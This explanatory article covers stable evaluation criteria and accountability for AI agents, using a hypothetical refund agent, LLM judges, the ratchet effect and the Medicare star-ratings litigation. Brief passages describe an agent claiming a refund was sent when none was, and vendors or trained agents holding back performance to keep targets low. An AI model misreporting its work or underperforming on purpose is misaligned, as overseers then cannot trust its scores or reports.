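# Stable evaluation criteria and accountability for AI agents

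## What does it mean to hold an AI agent to account by a score?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. It might search a database, fill in a form or send an email, and each step depends on the result of the last. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and deal with customers. The decision to keep an agent often rests on a score that summarises its performance on many tasks over weeks or months. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, a position paper without new data, that organisations now rely on evaluation results to decide whether to deploy an agent, widen its scope or roll back a change to it. They therefore want organisations to keep the tests, thresholds and grading logic as evidence. Without those records, they argue, accountability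 declines into informal judgement and justification after the fact.

### A quarterly review, step by step

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. A vendor built the agent on an AI developer's model, and under the contract the retailer reviews the agent's work every quarter. The retailer and its figures are hypothetical. The task follows an illustrative one in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

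Each week the retailer picks forty refund requests from its recent tickets and replays them in a test copy of its order system, with a second language model playing the customer. Each request is a task, meaning a fixed starting point plus a statement of what counts as success. Here the agent has to verify the customer's identity, look up the refund policy, pay back no more than $100, send a confirmation and resolve the ticket within ten turns of conversation. Software called a harness runs the agent on the task, gives it tools and records what it does. (Usage varies. Anthropic's engineers also use "harness" for the software that turns a model into an agent in the first place, which here counts as part of the agent.)

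A transcript is the record of one run. The retailer also needs the outcome, which is the state of the order system when the run ends, because the two may not match. For example, an agent may write that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one.

Ordinary code then grades part of the agent's work by checking the outcome and searching the transcript for the identity check and the confirmation. It cannot determine whether the agent treated the customer decently, so a language model, called a judge, grades that against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

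An aggregation rule combines these separate results into one. Anthropic describes rules that require every check to pass, rules that require a weighted total to reach a threshold, and mixtures of the two. The choice of rule can determine whether a run passes. Suppose the agent paid the right refund and took every required step but explained its decision badly, failing one of three rubric criteria. If every check must pass, the run fails. If the outcome is worth 50 points, the required steps 20 and each rubric criterion 10, with a pass mark of 80, the same run scores 90 and passes.

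Evaluators must also choose how to score repeated runs. An agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Anthropic recommends requiring success on every run where customers expect consistently reliable behaviour.

For simplicity, the retailer runs each request once and counts a run as a pass only if it passes every check. Each thirteen-week quarter has 520 runs, and the pass mark is 85%. In the first quarter 458 runs pass (88%), so the retailer keeps the agent and pays the vendor in full. In the second quarter 421 pass (81%), so the retailer withholds part of the fee and asks for a retrained version. It may withdraw the agent if the third quarter is no better.

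The quarter is the evaluation period, during which the retailer records the agent's performance before giving a verdict. The instrument is everything that turned the agent's behaviour into the figure of 81%: the tasks, harness, grading code, judge and aggregation rule.

### How a judge applies a rubric

The rubric in the refund task has three criteria: the agent should show empathy for the customer's frustration, explain the resolution clearly, and base its response on what the policy lookup returned. To grade a run, software sends the judge a prompt containing the rubric, the transcript and instructions for formatting the reply. The judge typically replies with a verdict on each criterion and sometimes a reason. The software then extracts the verdicts and aggregates them. Because the judge is a language model, its verdicts depend on its weights, the wording of the prompt and its settings.

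Firms grade agents this way because the alternatives have drawbacks. Grading with code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to fail valid answers that do not match the expected pattern, and a text search cannot establish that an explanation was clear. Human experts can judge clarity, and Anthropic treats their judgement as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, went from manual grading to judges that apply criteria written by its product team, and people periodically check the judges' calibration.

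That last step is necessary because judges have known faults. A judge can give the same transcript different verdicts. El Filali and Bedar list documented biases towards longer answers, assertive answers and output from the judge's own model family. They add that judges vary in strictness when a rubric is too vague. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, so the retailer would do better to replace "explained clearly" with a requirement that the agent state the amount, the payment method and the expected date. El Filali and Bedar also prefer pass-or-fail verdicts to five-point scales, because one grader's 3 may be another's 4, and they recommend letting the judge return "Unknown" when there is too little evidence.

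### Who answers, and to whom

A score becomes part of accountability only when somebody has to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a parliament or a court. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on that last element because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences can also be rewards, and the forum need not be the party that assigned the work.

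Judgement also needs a standard. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a 2015 definition by Olsen that includes formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct. Together, these accounts give accountability four parts: who answers, to whom, by what standard, and with what consequence. In the example, the vendor answers to the retailer. The standard is the service the retailer asked for, including the 85% pass mark, and the consequence is the fee and perhaps the contract. Without the consequence, the quarterly score would report on the vendor's service without holding the vendor to account.

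The retailer needs a score because it faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when a principal delegates work to an agent whose goals may differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this to AI. Before deployment, a firm has limited information about what an AI agent can do in its setting, and afterwards it may struggle to establish whether the agent did the job well. Employers address the same difficulty with ongoing supervision and performance reviews, and the quarterly score is a review of this kind. But Kolt points out that the problem with human agents is mostly motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence. An AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation has no private interest in doing so. The vendor does have private interests, and it is likely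 to know more than the retailer about what it changed last month, so the retailer also has the familiar principal-agent problem with the vendor.

The AI agent itself is not among those who answer, so "holding an agent to account" is shorthand for holding people and organisations to account. Penalties deter people because people value money, freedom and reputation. Kolt argues that AI agents do not value such things by default, and that designing them to care about their own resources would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency exists to prevent. Retraining or withdrawing the agent changes which system handles refunds next quarter. That may be exactly what the retailer wants, but it is a repair rather than a penalty, and the burden of it falls on people and organisations.

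Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, reach a similar position in their summary of a workshop of more than forty experts. AI systems lack legal personality, so accountability ultimately rests with humans and organisations, but how to divide it among developers, deployers, platforms and users remains an open question. In the example, a bad score can cost several parties at once:

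- The version of the agent that scored badly goes back for retraining or out of service.
- The developer may have to improve the underlying model, or may lose the vendor's business.
- The vendor loses part of its fee and possibly the contract.
- The retailer has to find a replacement, and it faces the customers whose refunds went wrong.

Kolt proposes dividing legal liability according to which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. He also points to a rule in American agency law under which a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Both proposals are arguments about what the law should be. If a court adopted such a negligence rule, the quarterly score would help the retailer show that it had supervised the agent.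 But if the retailer kept the agent on after a score of 81%, the score could also be used against it, as evidence that it had been warned.

### Four explanations for one falling score

The score fell by seven points between the first quarter and the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 520 independent runs a quarter, the drop is about three times the standard error of the difference. The change could be in the agent, the cases it handles, the instrument, or the standard that the retailer wants the instrument to reflect.

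**The agent may have changed.** The vendor may have moved to a newer model or edited the agent's instructions. If the new version omits the confirmation message in about one in twelve of the runs that would otherwise have passed, that alone accounts for the fall. An agent can also change without a new release. Tabassi and colleagues note that a deployed agent's behaviour may shift as its environment and its interactions with users change. Agents that remember past users are an obvious example.

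Suppose the agent passes 92% of simple requests and 52% of requests involving several deliveries. If 10% of requests are the harder kind, its score is 88%. If the retailer starts selling furniture and that share rises to 27.5%, the score drops to 81%, even though the agent handles each kind as well as before.

The fault may lie in the instrument that produces the score. The company that supplies the judge may have updated it, and the new judge may apply "explained clearly" more strictly, failing 37 runs that the old one would have passed. Other faults are less visible. El Filali and Bedar describe serving software that silently cuts off the end of an overlong prompt, so the model fails a question it never received. Files left over from one run can also lower or raise the results of the next. In an example from Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a newer model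 seemed to be a clear improvement, but it tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra, an engineer on Anthropic's Applied AI team, repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

In May the retailer decides that it would rather offer an exchange before a refund, and it updates the policy that the agent looks up. The agent offers exchanges and some customers accept, but the grading code fails those runs because it still checks for a processed refund. The agent did what the retailer now wants and was graded by January's standard. Measurement specialists would call this a failure of construct validity, which Tabassi and colleagues explain as whether a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture.

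An instrument can also fail to measure the standard accurately when neither has changed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in a public test of customer-service agents. The run failed the evaluation as written, even though the model had found a better solution for the user.

Whichever of the four explanations is correct, the vendor loses money under the contract because 81 is below 85. But only a worse agent is plainly the vendor's responsibility. If the requests became harder, the parties would have to ask what mix of work the vendor had agreed to handle. If the judge became stricter, nobody's work got worse, and if the policy changed, whoever left the grading code unchanged made the error. A steady score would not show that the agent had stayed the same either, because a worse agent and a more lenient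 judge can together produce 88% two quarters running.

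## Why does changing the criteria mid-period undermine accountability?

Suppose the retailer keeps the refund agent for a third quarter. At the end of the ninth week, a manager decides that the agent should ask every customer why they are returning the product. The retailer adds this to the checks that every run in the quarter has to pass, including runs already completed. By then the agent has completed 360 of the quarter's 520 runs, and it never asked the question because nobody had told it to. Even if it performs perfectly for the last four weeks, only 160 runs, or 31%, can pass, and the pass mark is 85%.

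The vendor has four complaints. It had no chance to meet the new standard in the first nine weeks (notice). Nobody can tell from comparing 31% with the previous quarter's 81% whether the agent got better or worse (attribution). The retailer had seen nine weeks of results when it chose the new check (discretion). And if the retailer made the standard harder because the agent was doing well, the vendor has learned that good results bring harder tests (incentives). Attribution and discretion would be problems even if the agent could not respond to rules at all. Notice and incentives matter only if someone can respond to a rule or anticipate the next one, and at present that is mainly the vendor.

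### Notice

The argument from notice comes from the philosophy of law. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, imagined a ruler called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, each pointing to a condition that law must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists the conditions: rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should follow the rules they have declared. The retailer's new check is not prospective, and if the retailer did the same every quarter, its rules would not be stable either. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a course page, quotes Fuller's claim that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that "came into existence only after he had acted".

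Part of the reason is practical, since a rule cannot guide conduct that is already over. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that laws both set requirements for citizens and instruct officials how to respond when citizens don't comply. A retroactive law is useless for the first purpose but may work well for the second. Similarly, the late check came too late to affect nine weeks of the agent's work, but the retailer's accounts department can still use it to withhold the fee.

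If Kolt is right that AI agents do not by default value money or reputation, adding the check late and without warning does not seem to wrong the agent. The agent can still use notice, because it will probably start asking the question with the next ticket if the vendor adds the requirement to its instructions. It only needs to be able to follow instructions, and doesn't need interests of its own. The late check is unfair to the vendor, who bears the loss and, with notice, could have edited the instructions, retrained the agent, asked for a higher fee or declined the work. The retailer also loses, because it wanted to know why products were coming back and collected no answers for nine weeks.

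So notice helps mostly because the developer or vendor can act on it, and how much they need depends on what they would have to do. Changing the agent's instructions might take a day, including tests. If the new criterion requires a skill the underlying model lacks, a week's notice helps very little.

The Pomona page raises the objection to Fuller that someone directing henchmen to do evil would also have to give clear orders in advance, so these conditions may have nothing to do with morality. If so, the case for notice doesn't require anyone to settle the moral status of an AI agent. Even an evaluator who cares only about getting refunds handled in a certain way has to announce the standard before the work begins.

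Fuller also accepted that general rules, announced in advance, do not suit every task. According to the encyclopedia, he treated "managerial direction" as a different way of ordering activity, and much of what the retailer does with its agent is direction of this kind. It can change the refund policy on Tuesday and expect the agent to follow the new one on Wednesday. The argument from notice applies instead when the retailer judges the vendor on work already done.

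### Attribution

Suppose a firm scores its customer-service agents on the percentage of requests they resolve, weighted at 70%, and the percentage they answer within a set time, weighted at 30%. An agent that resolves 80% of its requests and answers 50% in time scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71. Halfway through the evaluation period, the firm changes the weights to 90% and 10%. The same agent, behaving exactly as before, now scores 77.

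Now suppose the agent also gets slightly worse, resolving 78% and answering 48% in time. Under the new weights it scores 75. A manager who sees the score rise from 71 to 75 will naturally think the agent has improved, when it has declined on both measures.

The four-point rise combines a six-point gain from the new weights (71 to 77 for the old behaviour) with a two-point loss from the change in behaviour (77 to 75). The two published scores, 71 and 75, show only the total. To separate the two effects, someone has to score the old behaviour under the new criteria, which gives the missing 77.

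Changing the criteria affects some uses of a score more than others. El Filali and Bedar distinguish between ranking systems against each other and checking that a change to one system has not broken it. For the second purpose, they write, the absolute score matters less than its trajectory. After changing its criteria, a firm can still rank agents if it applies the new criteria to every agent it is comparing, but it can't follow an agent's trajectory across the change unless somebody re-scores the earlier runs. The retailer needs that trajectory for its quarterly review, to see whether the agent has recovered from a bad quarter.

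If the score rises six points because the retailer changed the weights, the vendor has no conduct to answer for. An unearned rise is as much of a problem as an unearned fall, although the vendor is less likely to complain about it.

None of this depends on the agent having goals or foresight. A doctor who switches to another brand of thermometer halfway through an illness has the same difficulty. It is in one respect easier to overcome with AI agents than with employees, because a firm can keep transcripts of every run and may be able to run last quarter's version again. But a failure on re-scoring doesn't show that the agent couldn't have met the new criterion. In the retailer's third quarter, the first 360 runs all fail the new check because the agent never asked the question, and it had not been instructed to ask it.

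### Discretion

The firm has a second agent, B, which resolves 70% of its requests and answers 80% on time. The firm plans to keep whichever agent scores higher.

| | Resolution | Speed | Score at 70/30 | Score at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 50 | 71 | 77 |
| Agent B | 70 | 80 | 73 | 71 |

B wins under the original weights and A wins under the new ones. They tie at 72.5 when resolution carries 75% of the weight, so a manager who prefers A only has to argue that resolution deserves more than that. This is easy to argue, because customers who contact a refund service want a refund, and a quick reply that doesn't solve the problem is not much use to them. A manager who prefers B could argue about as easily that slow replies drive customers to a competitor.

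The problem is that the manager chose between these arguments after seeing the table. If the firm had settled on 90/10 in advance, A's win would have been some evidence that A suited its needs, because B could have won. But if the manager would have changed the old weights only if A was losing under them, A was going to win either way, and the firm can't learn anything about the two agents from the result.

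The more criteria a manager can choose from, the easier it is to find one that favours a preferred agent. Suppose two agents are equally good, so that chance decides which leads on each criterion. With five independent criteria, the probability that the manager's favourite leads on at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the manager would still usually find a favourable criterion quickly. The manager need not be dishonest, because people can sincerely come to believe that the measure on which their preferred option does well was the important one all along.

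AI agents make it more tempting to change the criteria mid-period because their past results are easy to rescore, which also makes attribution easier to fix. Once a firm has stored the results of several thousand runs, it can try another set of weights in seconds. To try a new criterion on human employees, a manager would often have to observe them again.

The interests that matter here are the evaluator's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the worry about arbitrary rule to the seventeenth century, when John Locke contrasted government by "established standing Laws" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", meaning, among other things, that the ruler was making up the rules along the way. Fuller thought that one merit of governing through law was that it constrained the ruler as well as the ruled. Fixed criteria similarly constrain the evaluator. If a manager recommends agent A and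 the weights were set before the results came in, the manager's superiors can check the recommendation against a standard that the manager did not choose for the occasion. El Filali and Bedar give a related reason to begin evaluating early in development, because a team can still shape its success criteria then instead of retrofitting them.

### Incentives and the ratchet effect

Economists studying centrally planned economies noticed that a factory that exceeded its target one year tended to receive a higher target the next, so managers learned not to exceed their targets by much. Martin Weitzman formally analysed this ratchet effect in a 1980 article on the "ratchet principle" and performance incentives.

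Suppose a vendor on a two-quarter contract can produce at most 100 units of satisfactory work a quarter. Each quarter, it earns $1 for every unit above its target. The first quarter's target is 60 units, and the client sets the second quarter's target equal to the first quarter's output.

| Output, first quarter | Output, second quarter | Pay, first quarter | Pay, second quarter | Total pay | Total output |
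|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $40 | $0 | $40 | 200 |
| 80 | 100 | $20 | $20 | $40 | 180 |
| 60 | 100 | $0 | $40 | $40 | 160 |

The vendor earns $40 in total, whatever it does in the first quarter. Each extra unit it produces then earns a dollar but raises the next target by one, which takes the dollar away. The same holds over any number of quarters, provided that output never falls below the target. The payments are y₁ − 60, y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₂ and so on, where y is output, and they add up to the final quarter's output minus 60. If work costs the vendor anything, it should do the minimum until the last quarter. If the client had kept the target at 60, full output in both quarters would have earned $80, and each unit held back would have cost the vendor a dollar.

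Under this rule, if missing a target carries no penalty, a vendor that produced nothing in the first quarter would have a target of zero in the second and could earn $100.

Most clients would move the target only part of the way toward the latest output. In Weitzman's model, the target closes a fraction λ of that gap each period. One extra unit today then raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and later targets by progressively smaller amounts. If the arrangement continues indefinitely and the interest rate per period is r, the present value of an extra unit falls from the full bonus b to b × r/(r + λ). At an interest rate of 2% a quarter, the vendor keeps about 4 cents of each bonus dollar if the target closes half the gap and about 17 cents if it closes a tenth, so even a fairly gradual adjustment removes most of the incentive.

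A client may be unable to commit to a promise not to raise the target. Weitzman had treated the rule for revising targets as given. In a 1985 model by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, a planner sets new incentives each period, using what it has learned about the firm, and cannot bind itself in advance. Once a productive firm reveals how much it can do, the planner will want to use that information. The firm can see this coming, so it may pass itself off as less productive than it is.

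For AI agents, the argument applies mainly to whoever controls the agent's release. A vendor that expects good results to raise later targets might hold back a better version until the last quarter of a contract, or limit how much computing the agent uses on each request. An agent that handles one refund at a time and retains nothing between runs can't trade this quarter's results for next quarter's. But if a developer trained an agent to maximise its total pay over several quarters, and good results raised later targets, training would tend to reinforce whatever behaviour kept the targets low, even if the agent never formed anything like a plan.

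A vendor might choose not to hold back if it worries that a rival will take the contract or wants a strong result to show other customers. The models show what a vendor could gain by holding back, not how often vendors do so. Freezing the criteria within each quarter would not remove the ratchet, since the client can still raise the target between quarters. The vendor needs an assurance that covers the whole period in which the client could use its good results to justify a higher target.

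### When the late change is a correction

The original criteria were worth keeping in the earlier cases, but not in the retailer's second quarter, because the grading code marked exchanges as failures even when the updated policy called for them. If a rule against late changes kept the retailer from correcting the code until the quarter ended, the vendor would lose money for following instructions.

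Legislation raises the same difficulty. *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* (2021), a post on the legal blog Ius et Iustitium, observes that retroactive laws are very convenient when someone discovers a problem with the law, but have also been a favourite tool of tyrannies.

Here, advance notice favours the vendor, who knew the policy and built the agent to follow it. Repairing the grading code would bring the scoring back into line with the standard the retailer had announced. In the third quarter, by contrast, the question about returned products was new to everyone. So it matters whether a late change alters the standard or corrects how it is applied. The two sides will sometimes disagree about which it is, especially where the original criterion was vague.

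Discretion is harder to deal with, because people tend to look for errors where they dislike the result. In the second quarter, 421 of the 520 runs passed. Suppose the retailer wants to keep the agent, and its staff review the 99 failures and find 21 that should have passed. The total rises to 442, exactly 85%, and the vendor gets its full fee. All 21 corrections may be right, but nobody has checked the 421 passes. If 15 of those should have failed, the correct score is 427, or 82%. So even a justified correction has to cover every run that the fault could have affected, passes as well as failures.

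The retailer can also correct the injustice without changing the score. It could leave 81% on the record, state that the grading code had mishandled exchanges, and waive the deduction from the vendor's fee. This keeps the measurement separate from the decision based on it. The waiver is still discretionary, but it is visible, and the retailer's managers have to defend it as a decision about the fee. Quietly changing the grading code would have the same effect on the fee, but the new score would look like a fact about the agent.

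The objection does show that late changes shouldn't be banned outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ancient writers on the rule of law accepted that general rules work badly in some cases, which judges should decide by equity, but they wanted judges to do so as little as possible. A similar presumption against exceptions seems right for evaluations, so the person who wants a late change should have to justify it. What justification is sufficient, and who should approve it, are questions about amendments.

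### The Medicare star ratings

An American health insurance lawsuit raised a similar question, with about $250 million at stake. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and under its Medicare Advantage option private insurers provide the cover in return for government payments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, publishes a rating of one to five stars for each plan every October. A higher rating can bring a plan extra money and more customers. SCAN Health Plan, a non-profit insurer based in California, held 4.5 stars from 2018 to 2023. In September 2023 CMS told SCAN that its rating for 2024 would be 3.5.

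The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) likens CMS's star ratings to grading a class on a curve. CMS gives each plan a raw score on measures such as the percentage of discharged patients who return to hospital within 30 days. A statistical method then groups similar scores together. The boundaries between the groups, called cut points, determine how many stars a plan earns on each measure, and a weighted average of the measures gives its overall rating. Because the cut points depend on how all the plans perform, no plan can know exactly where they will fall while it is doing the work.

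CMS had limited this uncertainty in 2019 by adopting a rule, which the court calls the guardrail, that cut points on measures scored from 0 to 100 could move by no more than five percentage points from one year to the next. In 2020 it adopted another rule, to remove extreme outliers before sorting the scores. Most of the outliers were very low scores, so removing them tended to push some cut points up by much more than five points.

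CMS first applied the guardrail in the 2023 ratings and the outlier rule in the 2024 ratings. If it had measured the five-point limit from the actual 2023 cut points, the outlier rule might have taken years to have its full effect. So it recalculated the 2023 cut points as though it had already removed the outliers, and measured the limit from those instead.

The choice of baseline could change a plan's rating. Suppose that last year's cut point for four stars was 70, that it would have been 76 without outliers, and that this year's data put it at 78. If CMS measures the limit from 70, this year's cut point can be no higher than 75, so a plan with a raw score of 76 earns four stars. If CMS measures from 76, the cut point can go as high as 81, so it stays at 78 and the same plan earns three stars.

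The choice lowered SCAN's stars on two measures and its overall rating by half a star. With the actual cut points, SCAN would have had 4 stars and been eligible for about $250 million in additional funding. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge sides with SCAN Health Plan in dispute with CMS*, citing SCAN's representative Jain, attributes the $250 million to the whole fall from 4.5 stars to 3.5, but the court attributes it to the half-star between 3.5 and 4. The rest of the fall had other causes. The attribution problem recurs here because the published ratings for 2023 and 2024 show a full star's decline without showing that half of it came from the way CMS applied the guardrail.

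On 3 June 2024 Judge Carl Nichols ruled for SCAN, on narrower grounds than the fairness of late changes. SCAN accepted that CMS had the legal power to remove outliers and even to use hypothetical cut points for a year, but argued that the regulation in force didn't allow this. Nichols agreed that "the prior year's cut point" could only reasonably mean the actual one. CMS had described its intention in 2020 in the explanatory preambles to its proposed and final rules, but it had never written the exception into the regulation. CMS failed the one of Fuller's conditions that requires officials to follow the rules they have declared.

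The ruling only indirectly supports the argument from notice. CMS contended that any error was harmless because SCAN had known about the plan and had been free to comment on it. The court rejected this because the resulting rating would cost SCAN millions of dollars. Jain told Fierce Healthcare that SCAN had read the regulations closely and that the agency's interpretation had somewhat surprised it. But the preambles could not override the regulation, whether or not SCAN had noticed them. In a comparable dispute over an AI agent, a contract might limit how far the pass mark can move, and the client might send an email announcing an exception for this year.

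An evaluator can have a sound reason for changing a calculation and still owe the parties the transition it promised them. CMS's loss did not mean that its new method was bad. Outliers can let a single insurer's results strongly influence the cut points. When another insurer, Alignment, challenged the outlier rule, the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) found that CMS had adequately explained why removing outliers gave a more accurate picture of representative plans.

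In an accompanying *Order* (2024), Nichols set aside SCAN's 3.5-star rating and barred CMS from using it to decide on bonus payments. A second judge ruled similarly on 7 June in a case brought by the insurer Elevance, according to *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024), which Zing Health, a third insurer, filed in its own dispute. Six days later, CMS officials Coleman, Duran and Lazio (2024) announced in *Update to 2025 Quality Bonus Payment Determinations* that the agency had recalculated the 2024 ratings for all plans.

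CMS adopted the recalculated bonus rating only where it was higher than a plan's existing one. This protected insurers that had relied on the ratings published in October, but it also meant that the bonus ratings no longer reflected a single method. The late correction also disrupted bidding. Plans whose bonus rating rose could revise their bids for 2025, but they had to submit them by 28 June, about two weeks after the announcement.

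SCAN returned to court in 2026 to contest its rating for that year. In SCAN Health Plan's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 31 July, the insurer alleges that CMS changes the detailed definitions of its measures every year in technical notes, without the formal rulemaking that the law requires. SCAN relies on a May 2026 ruling in favour of another insurer, Clover, and asks the court to recalculate its rating without ten of the measures. SCAN says this would raise its rating from 4 stars to 4.5, which would be worth $125 million. These are one side's claims, and the legal argument may be correct whatever its effect on the rating. But SCAN asked for the ten measures to be removed after working out that this would help it, and an insurer whose rating depended on them would have had little reason to sue.

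## Which parts of an evaluation have to be frozen?

A freeze is a commitment to leave named parts of an evaluation unchanged until a stated date. For the score to measure the agent, those parts must include everything that could change the score while the agent stays the same. Freezing only the criteria is not enough, because an update to the judge or another part of the evaluation can also change the score.

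The most reliable way to pin a file is to record its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast hashes with names that people assign. In Git, the most common tool for tracking versions of code, every saved version has an identifier computed from its content, while somebody can move a tag such as "v1.0" to different code. Programs also depend on other people's software libraries, which their maintainers update independently. An evaluator can preserve the versions used by archiving a container, which packages a program with the software it needs to run.

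### Criteria, weights, aggregation and pass mark

The scoring rules and pass mark are text and arithmetic, so they are the easiest parts to freeze. Both parties keep a dated copy and its hash. Problems usually come from rules that nobody wrote down. Suppose the contract sets the pass mark at "85% of runs" but doesn't say how to count runs that crash before anyone can grade them. Of the retailer's 520 runs, 430 pass, 70 fail and 20 crash. If the crashes count as failures, the score is 82.7% and the vendor misses the pass mark. If the retailer leaves them out, the score is 86% and the vendor gets its full fee.

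The number of attempts is another such rule. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations in a UK government code repository, reports that GPT-5 passed 58% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The benchmark's own leaderboard gives 62.5%. Inspect Evals used one attempt per task and the leaderboard used four, and their limits on messages also differed. The gap is smaller than the standard error of seven points, so it may be due to chance, but nobody could explain it without knowing both rules.

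### Tasks and simulated customers

The retailer draws forty new requests every week, so it can't freeze the tasks, but it can freeze the rule for drawing them. In the earlier example, the score fell seven points because the share of requests with several deliveries rose. A rule that fixes this share would have prevented the drop.

A task set that never changes keeps its mistakes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, tests AI agents on public benchmarks, including the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. HAL now also reports results on a subset without the faulty tasks. In one place it calls this subset "τ-bench (airline)",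 a name that also fits the full set. A score under that name means little unless the evaluator also records which tasks it covers.

An agent's score can depend heavily on which language model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the user. Across 375 business tasks, the average score moved by 15.2 points, more than twice the fall that cost the vendor part of its fee. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user broke its instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the score, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful run. A retailer's test could therefore become easier while the score stayed steady, because the agent would not need to ask for details, such as an order number, that the customer had already given.

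The retailer needs to freeze the simulated customer's model, prompt and settings. It should also read some transcripts, since the score alone may not reveal a change.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score is 62.7% with the Standard harness, at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a lower effort. At maximum effort the Provider Adapter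 score is 98.6%, so the harness accounts for a difference of about 36 points.

OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

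Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The criterion "can solve these games" is incomplete unless it specifies what the model is allowed to remember. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

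The retailer has to decide which parts of the system belong to the agent and which belong to the harness. If the vendor gives the agent a better memory, the agent has improved and its score should rise. If the retailer's test software starts giving the agent a summary of each customer's past orders, or allows fifteen turns instead of ten, the score may rise even though the agent hasn't improved. The retailer therefore needs to freeze the harness's settings as well as its code.

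OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget when comparing systems, and choosing the harness or set of harnesses in advance. It gives the example of METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When METR moved its evaluations to different software, it announced the change and retested models on the new software.

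### Grading code

Grading can introduce errors into an evaluation even though a hash can pin the grading code exactly. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed results from the published files of two carefully maintained leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, without running any agent. Liu found four kinds of error, three of which involve grading.

HAL ran nine models on the airline tasks through two agent designs: Tool-Calling, which was made for this benchmark, and the Generalist, which was meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose solution involves reading or changing the database, the Generalist's published accuracy was 13 points lower. One could reasonably conclude that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

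*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes a τ-bench task if the database ends in the correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information. But the code checks this only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit. The customer usually didn't reply with the signal, so the check never ran and HAL recorded the run as a failure. Liu found that the code had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. Grading the missing runs by the same rule raised the Generalist's accuracy from 30% to 43% and eliminated its 13-point gap with Tool-Calling.

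Most of that gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark counts these as passed whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing very little. The same rule already benefited Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but 43% probably makes both the agent and the benchmark look better than they are. On tasks that required a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and it made the required change in all 23 runs that newly passed. The Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, down from eight.

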